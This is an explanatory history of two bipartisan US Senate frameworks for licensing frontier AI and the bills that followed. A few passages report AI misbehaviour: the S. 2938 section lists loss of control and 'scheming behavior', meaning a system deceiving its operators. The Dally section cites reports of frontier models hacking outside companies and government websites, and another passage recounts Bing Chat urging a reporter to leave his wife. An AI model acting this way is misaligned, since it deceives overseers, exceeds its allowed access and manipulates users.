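# The Blumenthal–Hawley and Romney–Reed–Moran–King frameworks for frontier AI, 2023 to 2024

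## What the two frameworks were and how they came about

In September 2023 and April 2024, two bipartisan groups of US senators published outlines for a federal law on the most capable AI systems. Both would have required developers of these systems to get a government license. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote the first, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, dates it September 8, while AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, gives September 7. Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) published the second, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, on April 16, 2024. As of December 2026, neither framework has become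 law, nor has either of the bills the two groups later introduced.

Blumenthal and Hawley were the chair and the senior minority member of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Their five-paragraph framework treats licensing as one of several ways to hold AI companies accountable for harms ranging from deepfakes to breaches of privacy. Romney, Reed, Moran and King addressed only the danger that someone might use a future model to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They sent a letter and a two-page outline to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and to the three senators who ran the Senate's AI working group with him. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) reproduces the letter, which the four described as "an attempt to start a dialogue."

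### From a framework to a law

A framework here is a published statement of what a law should contain. It is not a bill and has no legal force. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the Blumenthal–Hawley text as a blueprint for future laws. According to *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework* (2023), a news report from the same week, the two senators planned to introduce bills based on it. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023.

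A comparison of the frameworks with the later bills shows how much a framework can leave open. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted companies to register with "an independent oversight body" but did not decide where in the government it would sit, or what a company would pay for ignoring it. In AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a copy of the second text, the four senators list four candidates for the job: a new interagency body, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, or a new agency. They left the choice to Congress. (The database labels this document "enacted." The label is a mistake, since there was no bill for Congress to enact.)

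By December 2024, Romney, Reed, Moran and King had chosen the Department of Commerce. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy in their own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, which would set a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

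After a bill is introduced, the Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject, which for both of these bills was the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full Senate. It can also do nothing, and most bills stop there. As Solender (2026) points out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes on the floor. The 60 votes are needed to end debate, which a minority could otherwise prolong to prevent a vote on the bill, and a simple majority then passes it. Neither party has held 60 seats since 2023, so in practice an AI bill needs supporters in both. The House of Representatives must then pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto.

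As a shortcut, the Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on October 1, 2026 that an objection had just blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, although two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed.

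A bill also lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Its sponsors must then reintroduce it under a new number and start over. This happened to the Future of AI Innovation Act, a milder Senate bill about voluntary AI standards. AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists the original, from April 2024, as defunct, and Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported its reintroduction almost two years later.

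The Romney group's bill, S. 5616, had even less time. The senators introduced it on December 19, 2024, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended. It reached the second of seven steps from introduction to signature, according to Congress Docket's unofficial tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill belongs to the 119th Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. Newer proposals have since joined it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI on December 4, 2026. All three were still proposals, and one would create a full licensing regime.

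### Weights, thresholds and licenses

Much of the dispute depends on a few technical facts. An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists largely of model weights, an enormous list of numbers that computers adjust during training until the model performs well. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to any input. Producing them is very expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without its developer.

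For that reason a stolen copy of the weights is worse than a stolen password. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can turn away a customer, block a type of request, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machines. The new holder can retrain that copy to stop refusing dangerous requests and pass it on to others. The same is true when a developer publishes the weights on purpose, creating what is called an open-weight model, so a rule meant to stop theft soon raises questions about voluntary release.

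A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That definition is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether it is covered. One solution is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to any model whose training took more than a given number of arithmetic operations. The threshold that recurs in this debate is 10^26 operations. S. 5616 also defines the data centers it would cover, as sets of machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, with no losses, a training run would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

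Computation is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It also depends on hardware that someone has to buy or rent, which explains the interest in know-your-customer rules requiring sellers of chips and cloud computing to identify and vet their buyers. But computation is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and the four senators wanted the government to reconsider the figure regularly.

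A license is permission that a developer must hold before it may do something, such as release a model. Under liability, by contrast, a company acts first and answers in court if harm follows, while a duty to report lets it go ahead once it has told the government. The Romney group proposed a tiered license, whose grade would decide how widely a developer could share its model. S. 5616 used pre-deployment review, which lies between a license and a reporting duty. Officials check a model before release and may forbid the release, but the developer does not necessarily need a permit.

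### The setting: 2023

Licensing entered the Senate debate on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at the first of a series of hearings that Blumenthal and Hawley held in their subcommittee. The hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), begins with a recording that sounded like Blumenthal but was produced by software trained on his speeches, using words written by ChatGPT. Blumenthal then said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not make the same mistake with AI. The remedies he listed, including mandatory testing, access for independent researchers and liability for harm, reappeared in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework four months later. Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Richard Durbin, the chair of the full committee, doubted that Congress could keep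 up, because the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down.

The best-known witness, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, suggested that the government consider a combination of licensing and testing for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities. The law firm Pillsbury noted that Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, along with the Democrats Peter Welch and Cory Booker, supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the same hearing. It is hard to say how much Altman's testimony influenced anyone, but the framework that followed opens with licensing and uses OpenAI's own GPT-4 as its example of a model that should require registration. The White House later introduced a threshold based on computing power instead of capabilities.

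The issue of protecting model weights arose separately. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them. On July 21 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). The companies promised, among other things, to test the security of their systems, develop watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and treat model weights as core intellectual property. SiliconANGLE (2023) explained that the last commitment meant storing the weights in secure environments, limiting which employees could access them, and running programs to detect insider threats.

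Officials were also concerned about foreign governments. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The White House had already arranged cybersecurity briefings for the companies.

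No statute backed the commitments, so a company could abandon them. The promise also covered only "proprietary and unreleased model weights," in the words of PYMNTS's report on the announcement, *White House*. Meta, which had published the weights of Llama 2 three days before the announcement, remained free to publish more. On July 25, at the subcommittee's second AI hearing, witnesses including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged Congress to make sure developers protect their models from theft.

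Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework in early September, shortly before a third hearing on September 12 with Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. On September 13, according to the law firm Kramer Levin, Schumer opened the AI Insight Forums, a separate series of closed-door meetings with the heads of the large technology companies. The Romney group's letter grew out of these forums, which the group credited with educating senators. The group also drew on a September hearing of another subcommittee, on emerging threats, where witnesses testified that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models.

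President Biden acted before Congress did, issuing Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order gave federal agencies instructions on a very wide range of AI issues. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee, complained that it was "not just long, it is broad." Only a small part of it concerned frontier models. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters. Cloud providers had to report when foreign customers trained models of that size. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy to work out how to test models for dangerous capabilities. It did not require a license, so a developer that had filed its report could release its model.

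The Romney group took the figure of 10^26 directly from the order. In April 2024 the four senators asked for "a permanent framework," which an executive order could not provide because the next president can cancel it without asking Congress, whereas a law can be repealed only by a new law. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Both of the later bills still use 10^26 as their threshold.

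### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Sam Altman suggests licensing at the Senate subcommittee's first AI hearing |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased weights |
| July 25, 2023 | Witnesses at the second hearing urge protection of model weights |
| September 8, 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley announce their framework |
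| September 12–13, 2023 | The subcommittee holds its third hearing; Schumer opens the AI Insight Forums |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14110, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations |
| April 16, 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King publish their framework |
| December 19, 2024 | The same four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire), introduce S. 5616 |
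| January 3, 2025 | The 118th Congress ends and S. 5616 lapses |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| September 29, 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce S. 2938 |

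## Blumenthal and Hawley's case for licensing and liability

Blumenthal and Hawley argued mainly from the example of social media. Congress had left that industry to itself for years, and both senators thought this had harmed children and elections. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the September 12, 2023, hearing on the framework, Hawley says that Congress "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world" and calls the results nearly an unmitigated disaster. Blumenthal had made the same point in July, when he said that the mistake on social media "was to delay and disregard the danger," according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a release from his office.

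Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to act early this time, because Blumenthal expected AI to be even harder to contain than social media once it had spread. They also wanted enforceable rules, unlike the companies' promises to the White House. Blumenthal called the framework the first tough blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections" in his office's newsletter, *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023). He replied to colleagues who thought existing laws were enough that having laws on airline and drug safety doesn't remove the need for separate rules on cars and medical devices.

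### The five planks

The framework's first proposal is licensing. Companies would have to register with a new oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," for which the only example given is GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, for which the only example is facial recognition. A company with a small, simple model could therefore fall under the rules if the model identified faces.

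To get a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four programs. The senators named the programs without describing them, but other industries have similar ones. Risk management is a standing procedure for identifying what could go wrong and deciding what to do about it. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model before customers get it. Data governance covers where the training data come from and how the company handles them. Adverse incident reporting means telling the authorities when a model has caused harm. All four programs concern how a company operates. The plank does not set a result that a model must achieve in testing, or a level of risk at which the government should refuse a license.

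The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including effects on employment. The senators suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general, an office both had held, enforce the law as well. The body's staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried about "capture," in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, and the "revolving door," through which officials leave for jobs at companies they used to oversee. The senators did not say what those rules should be.

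Under the second plank, on liability, a company would have to answer in court if its models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other "cognizable harms," meaning harms that a court can recognize. The oversight body could take action against the company, and people harmed by an AI system could sue on their own under a private right of action. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Oversight of AI* (2023), warned its clients that these provisions could bring a spate of lawsuits.

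The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 does not apply to AI. Section 230 shields online services from most liability for what their users post, so a person defamed on a social network can usually sue the author but not the network. With a chatbot, it is less clear who the author is, because the model composes the text but learned to do so from text that other people wrote. A court might or might not extend the shield to the developer, and the senators wanted to settle the matter in advance.

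The same plank lists harms that Congress should prohibit directly: nonconsensual sexually explicit deepfakes of real people, child sexual abuse material made with generative AI, and election interference. Election interference is the hardest of these to ban. On the day of the hearing, Hawley joined Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Susan Collins in introducing a bill against deceptive AI-generated content in elections, but Blumenthal acknowledged that any ban on material in public debate risks violating the First Amendment.

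The framework does not specify how licensing would affect liability. A company might argue in court that the government had audited its precautions and found them good enough for a license. A statute would have to specify whether that was a defense, and if it was, licensing would weaken liability.

The framework's third plank, national security, calls on Congress to use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries engaged in gross human rights violations. Blumenthal compared the problem to nuclear proliferation. He said the United States cooperates with some of its adversaries on nuclear safety but does everything it can to keep American companies from helping their nuclear programs, partly by controlling a few "chokepoint" technologies. The Biden administration had restricted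 sales of some high-performance chips to China in October 2022, which he regarded as a first step. But an adversary that cannot import chips can still rent computing power from an American cloud provider, so he thought the provider should have to make sure that its customer "isn't the People's Liberation Army." These controls all apply to what companies sell or supply. The framework contains nothing on cybersecurity to prevent a foreign government from stealing a model.

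William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told Blumenthal that the nuclear comparison fails because AI has no chokepoint. Companies in Asia and Europe also make chips that can run AI. If foreign buyers could not get American chips, he said, they would buy others, programmers would write software for those instead, and the United States would lose its lead. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it had an interest in this argument. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, answered that a company or a country still has to decide how it wants its technology used, and should accept losing some business as a result. He proposed a single system of export controls covering chips, cloud computing and models.

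Hawley wanted to go further than the framework does. He asked Smith whether Microsoft, with a research center in Beijing and about 10,000 employees in China, was too entwined with the Chinese government. Smith said that the company had tight controls on what it offered there and that China accounted for only 1.5 percent of its revenue. Hawley suggested that Microsoft could therefore afford to leave. Smith thought it should stay, partly because American companies in China are better off keeping their data with Microsoft than with a Chinese provider.

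The fourth plank, on transparency, would make developers disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies that build on the model, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or mark them by another technical means, and users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The oversight body would also keep a public database of models, including significant incidents and failures that caused harm. The right to sue depends on much of this, because someone who loses a job or a loan through a model's mistake cannot sue over it without knowing that a model was involved.

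The fifth plank would protect consumers and children. Companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations would need "safety brakes," which include telling people when AI is making decisions, particularly adverse ones, and giving them a right to human review. Smith used the phrase differently at the hearing, to mean a way to shut off an AI system that controls the electrical grid, like a household circuit breaker. Consumers would also have control over how AI systems use their personal data. The senators asked for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but did not specify them.

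### What the witnesses made of the license

Smith gave licensing its firmest support at the September hearing. He called it "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and compared it to a driver's license, but said it would not solve every problem. He did not want one agency to do everything. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and would have to learn how to assess AI for that purpose. Blumenthal agreed that existing agencies had a role, but insisted on an oversight entity that could adapt their rules and adopt new ones.

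Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, then asked whether a company would need a license to train a model, to sell access to it, or to use it in a product. Smith thought it should mostly be a license to deploy. Boeing can build a new airplane, but the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify it before an airline flies it, and a future GPT could go through something similar. The developer might also have to notify the oversight body when a training run begins and ends. Smith's version is narrower than WIRED's account of the framework, in which only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4 at all. Under his version, an unlicensed company could still train a dangerous model and keep it on its own servers. The framework's wording allows either reading.

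Dally would have licensed applications instead of models. A model that determines a medical procedure needs strict rules, he said, and one that controls the temperature in a building does not. He thought it would be hard to regulate the creation of models because they are portable. The parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive, and people who could not train a model in the United States would train it elsewhere. He also wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models without huge barriers. Dally in effect accepted the first plank's coverage of high-risk uses and rejected its coverage of general-purpose models.

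Dally's approach works well for a thermostat but less well for a model that can do thousands of things, some of which its developer has not discovered. According to Crowell & Moring, Dally acknowledged in his testimony that frontier models may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities," and a developer cannot apply for a license for a use it does not know about. Smith gave the example of an academic who builds an open-source model that does only four things well, but that someone could use to create the next pandemic virus. That model would be cheap and narrow, and it would still need controls. Smith admitted that he did not know exactly who should need a license. If licenses were too hard to get, only a few big companies would have them, presumably including Microsoft.

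Dally also told the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence, meaning a system of broad human-level ability that escapes human control, was science fiction. Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true." Dally proposed keeping a person between a model's output and anything that could cause grievous harm. That is sensible advice, but it works only if companies follow it. Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) that by that fall, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked outside companies and government websites.

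Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, had the opposite complaint. He called audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures" that leave a company's financial incentives unchanged. He argued that companies turn such procedures into box-checking and carry on as before. This was a serious objection to the first plank, since a license based on four internal programs and an audit consists largely of procedures. Hartzog wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI systems, using established ideas such as manufacturers' liability for defective designs. He also proposed duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people whose data a company holds.

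Hartzog and the senators were furthest apart on facial recognition. The framework would license it, while Hartzog would ban biometric surveillance in public spaces, along with emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring, because he thought lawmakers who start with guardrails never ask whether a system should exist. Blumenthal said he took the warning about half measures "very much to heart," but neither he nor Hawley took up the proposed bans. Hartzog did praise the framework for bringing many different tools to the problem, and its liability provisions are close to what he wanted.

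Hawley spent little time on the design of a license and mostly wanted to know what Microsoft would do without one. He asked about Bing Chat, the company's chatbot, which accepted users as young as 13 and in February had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Smith said that the reporter had spent two hours trying to break the system and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. When Smith added that companies could now learn from the experience of real people, Hawley interrupted to say that this was exactly what worried him: "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig." He asked Smith to commit to a higher age limit. Smith would not, because he did not want to deprive an eighth grader of help with algebra. Smith said he was not asking for trust and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

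This exchange is probably the best short statement of the senators' case. It also shows a weakness in the license, since a company could maintain all four programs and still admit 13-year-olds. An age limit would have to come from the fifth plank, whose details the senators had not specified.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, doubted that the Senate could supply such missing details. He said most senators knew little about AI except that it might make life better if it didn't make it worse first, and that they were "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill. He expected small steps, such as his own bill with Senator Brian Schatz, which would require that consumers be told when a machine had generated what they were seeing and who owned the machine.

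CSET, a Georgetown University research center that studies technology and national security, raised a related problem in its comments on the framework. The government has to define safety, responsibility and harm before it can license AI developers. CSET did not oppose licensing, and its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. CSET suggested starting with the AI Incident Database, to which it contributes and which catalogs harms that AI systems have already caused. The database would help define familiar harms, such as deepfakes or discriminatory decisions. It would help less with harms that have not happened yet, including some of the worst raised at the hearing, such as an engineered virus.

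### From a license to a testing program

S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, differs greatly from the framework. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Anyone who develops a model above the 10^26 threshold would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over the model's code, training data and weights, which would create its own security risk. A developer that did not comply could not sell access to the model or release it as open source, and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

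The bill text published by the U.S. Senate contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before deployment, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described it as prohibiting deployment until a model meets them. A developer complies by participating in the program and supplying what the department requests. The department would test the model, using expert attackers to try to get past its safeguards, and would give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill does not authorize the department to block a model because of a bad report, so on a plain reading, a model that did terribly in the tests could still go on sale. Officials might try to read more into the duty to "participate," which the bill does not define.

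Licensing appears only in a list of subjects on which the department would advise Congress, along with standards and certification procedures. The first recommendations would be due 360 days after enactment, about nine months after the deadline for starting the program, and the department would update them every year. Congress would have to pass another law to require a license. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

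The bill's stated purpose is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing." This seems to answer CSET's point about definitions and Kennedy's about readiness, because the government would study the models before deciding what to require of them. But it would also delay those requirements, and the senators' main argument in 2023 had been that Congress should not wait.

The bill omits much of the framework. It has no private right of action, conflict-of-interest rules or public database, and no provisions on Section 230, export controls, watermarks or children. It also replaces the independent oversight body with a cabinet department. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley says the bill would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, but the testing would be classified, and the bill requires reports only to developers and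 Congress.

The senators kept some of their older concerns. The program would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," which include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. In 2023 Hawley had told Smith that he was scared AI would leave more blue-collar workers with nowhere to turn. But the list now begins with loss of control, and it includes "scheming behavior," in which a system deceives the people who run it. The department would also have to develop options, including possible nationalization, for managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly by its ability to match or exceed human performance across most tasks. None of this was in the framework, and it won the bill some new supporters. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risk of human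 extinction from AI, called the bill "an exciting step" with a handful of small issues.

Hawley and Blumenthal moved their accountability proposals into separate bills. In July 2025, two months before S. 2938, they introduced one on the personal data that companies use to train AI. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938, while Hawley promoted a liability bill that he planned to introduce. Roll Call reported that the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. If an AI agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, Hawley said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible." Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified that day, recommended strict liability for developers, which applies even to a company that has been careful. The hospital would have to prove under either rule that the agent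 caused the damage, but under Hawley's it would also have to prove that the developer had been reckless.

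## Romney, Reed, Moran and King's case for guarding against catastrophic misuse

On September 19, 2023, a week after Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing on their framework, Mitt Romney told another Senate subcommittee that in his own thinking about AI "the frightening side has the edge." He was the subcommittee's senior Republican, and its chair, Maggie Hassan, later cosponsored his bill. According to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*, he described four ideas he had heard in briefings: an international agreement on AI, a separate federal agency, a trial period in which experts try to abuse a new model before its public release, and control over where powerful chips go. He wasn't sure that the agreement or the chip controls were realistic. All four ideas appeared in some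 form in the framework he released with Reed, Moran and King seven months later, although international coordination received only one sentence, in the covering letter.

Romney also told the witnesses that he understood at most about half of their recommendations. He thought it "just not reasonable" to expect senators to learn the stages of AI development and draft a bill around them. Senator Kennedy had said much the same at the other hearing and concluded that Congress should take small steps. Romney preferred to delegate, saying that a chief executive facing several unfamiliar threats would first put someone in charge and then have that person hire experts on each one. This probably explains much of why the framework specifies the risks the government should look at but leaves most of the technical questions to an oversight entity.

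### Extreme risks, future models

The four senators' letter of April 16, 2024 (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024) begins with harms that had concerned Blumenthal and Hawley, including disinformation, bias, loss of privacy and threats to elections. The senators agreed that these problems needed solutions but left them to others. They asked that any comprehensive law also deal with "potential catastrophic risks" from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. They described their proposal as an addition to plans for other risks, so Congress could in principle have adopted both frameworks, in which case a company might have needed two licenses for the same model.

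The dangers described in the letter usually involve someone who intends harm. Terrorists or a hostile government might use a model to make a weapon, as might "a small group working in secret", a phrase the senators quoted from testimony by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory. An exception is a Department of Homeland Security warning that AI and biotechnology together could create new public health risks, whether deliberate or "incidental". The framework has no provision for a model that escapes its developer's control, which is the first danger listed in Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill.

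The senators conceded that a dedicated person, especially one with training in the field, could already find much of this knowledge on the internet. They thought the risk became clearer with a single tool that gathers the knowledge and gives it to non-experts who type simple questions. On this view, a model that contains no secret information can still be dangerous if it lets more people use what a few specialists already know.

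The group also limited its proposal to models that did not exist yet. The press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes frontier models as "the most advanced AI models that are still yet to be developed." Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) listed ChatGPT, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as frontier models when it described the framework, but the senators did not mean to regulate any of them. By contrast, Blumenthal and Hawley's example was GPT-4, which was already on the market.

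Covering only future models had a political advantage, because no company had to defend an existing product. It also meant the senators were asking for rules on systems that did not yet exist. They wanted the oversight entity to review the requirements regularly as officials learned more about the technology and the threats.

The senators' remaining concern was the effect on American companies. In their letter, they call the private sector "the engine that makes our economy the envy of the world" and insist that the domestic industry must keep an advantage over foreign adversaries and that new rules must not shut out new entrants. The compute threshold would help protect new entrants, since a startup that could not afford an enormous training run would never have to deal with the oversight entity. Romney hoped the proposal would start a discussion "without hampering American innovation."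 Reed sounded more impatient, saying, "We can't wait to act." The group gave the public until May 17, just over a month, to comment.

In June, Romney told Roll Call that the United States had still taken no regulatory action to restrict conduct that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences." He thought his proposal was unlikely to pass that year, "because we move as slow as molasses," particularly before an election.

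### Hardware, development and deployment

The framework would apply at three points in the life of a model, beginning with the hardware used to train it. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI development would report large purchases or heavy usage to the oversight entity. They would also have to identify and vet their customers, with special attention to foreign ones. The senators suggested taking the reporting threshold from President Biden's executive order. These reports could expose a developer that had not come forward. They would work less well for a company like Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, and so may not need to buy or rent much computing power from others.

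At the development stage, a company would have to notify the oversight entity before it started training a frontier model. It would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to keep the model from being stolen or leaked early. The senators added that Congress "could" require developers to report on their safeguards and cybersecurity. If a cloud provider reported a huge training run that no developer had declared, officials would know to ask about it. But the framework does not give the oversight entity power to stop a training run.

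That power comes at deployment, when a developer would have to undergo an evaluation and get a license before releasing a model. The evaluation "would only consider" whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. A model that discriminated against job applicants or gave bad medical advice could therefore pass if it had those safeguards. The framework leaves open who would carry out the evaluation.

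The license would come in tiers. A developer could release a low-risk model as open source, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or be available for limited public use. The Utah news outlet KSL, in *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*, compared this to the European Union's new AI rules, but the resemblance is loose. KSL described the European rules as giving more scrutiny to AI uses that pose a higher threat, whereas the senators' tiers would determine who could obtain a model, regardless of how they planned to use it.

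The Romney group was clearer than Blumenthal and Hawley about when a company would need permission. It wanted companies to give notice before training a model and get a license before releasing it, which is nearly what Brad Smith of Microsoft had suggested to Senator Ossoff.

### Four candidates for the oversight entity

The senators gave a short reason for each of the four bodies they thought could run the system.

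- An interagency body would work like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments in American businesses for threats to national security. It would draw on each department's specialists and coordinate their work.
- The Department of Commerce already contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.
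- The Department of Energy has expertise in high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories, and has long experience with classified information, including nuclear secrets.
- A new agency could take on risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions."

Whichever body Congress chose would need AI scientists and engineers, as well as experts on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. Other agencies could lend it the security experts. The body would also report to Congress on new risks, so the list of four risks could change.

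### From the framework to S. 5616

The bill that followed on December 19, 2024, had a somewhat different tone. The framework's title had referred to extreme risks, but the bill was called the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. In April, Romney had warned of enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large." His statement in the December release, the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, is largely the same but omits the reference to humanity. He now addressed it to Congress "and the incoming administration" of President-elect Donald Trump. Reed's remark about not waiting is also missing. Moran said that the sponsors had drawn on feedback from the technology industry, government and others.

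The bill added radiological weapons to the framework's four risks. These weapons, such as dirty bombs, spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The original list had left them out, although the April letter cited an experiment in which Matt Korda got a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb.

The senators chose the Commerce Department for the oversight entity but kept some of the interagency model. Under the text of S. 5616 published by the U.S. Senate, the new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office would coordinate with eight named bodies, including the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services. Each would have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with a background in national security would run the office.

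The bill would let the under secretary hire and pay up to 50 employees outside the normal civil service rules, which would help the office compete with AI companies for staff. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described the office as a team of 50 technical experts, but the limit applies only to these special hires, and the office could be larger or smaller. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office without saying how many years the money should last, and Congress would have to provide the money through a separate spending law.

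### Releasing a model under the bill

The bill would give Commerce a year from enactment to write the regulations, design the test and set the standards that a company must meet if it wants to sell a model it has trained.

The company first has to work out whether the bill covers its model. The model must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and it must be either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It must also be "accessible to users in the United States." Read literally, that condition would exclude a model still awaiting release, even though the bill is meant to require review before release. The sponsors can't have intended this, and a regulator would presumably have read the phrase to mean models intended for American users. A committee could fix the wording if it took up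 the bill.

The definition of a developer is also broad, covering anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. A small firm that fine-tuned a large open-weight model could therefore face some of the same duties as the company that built it, which would work against the sponsors' wish not to shut out new entrants.

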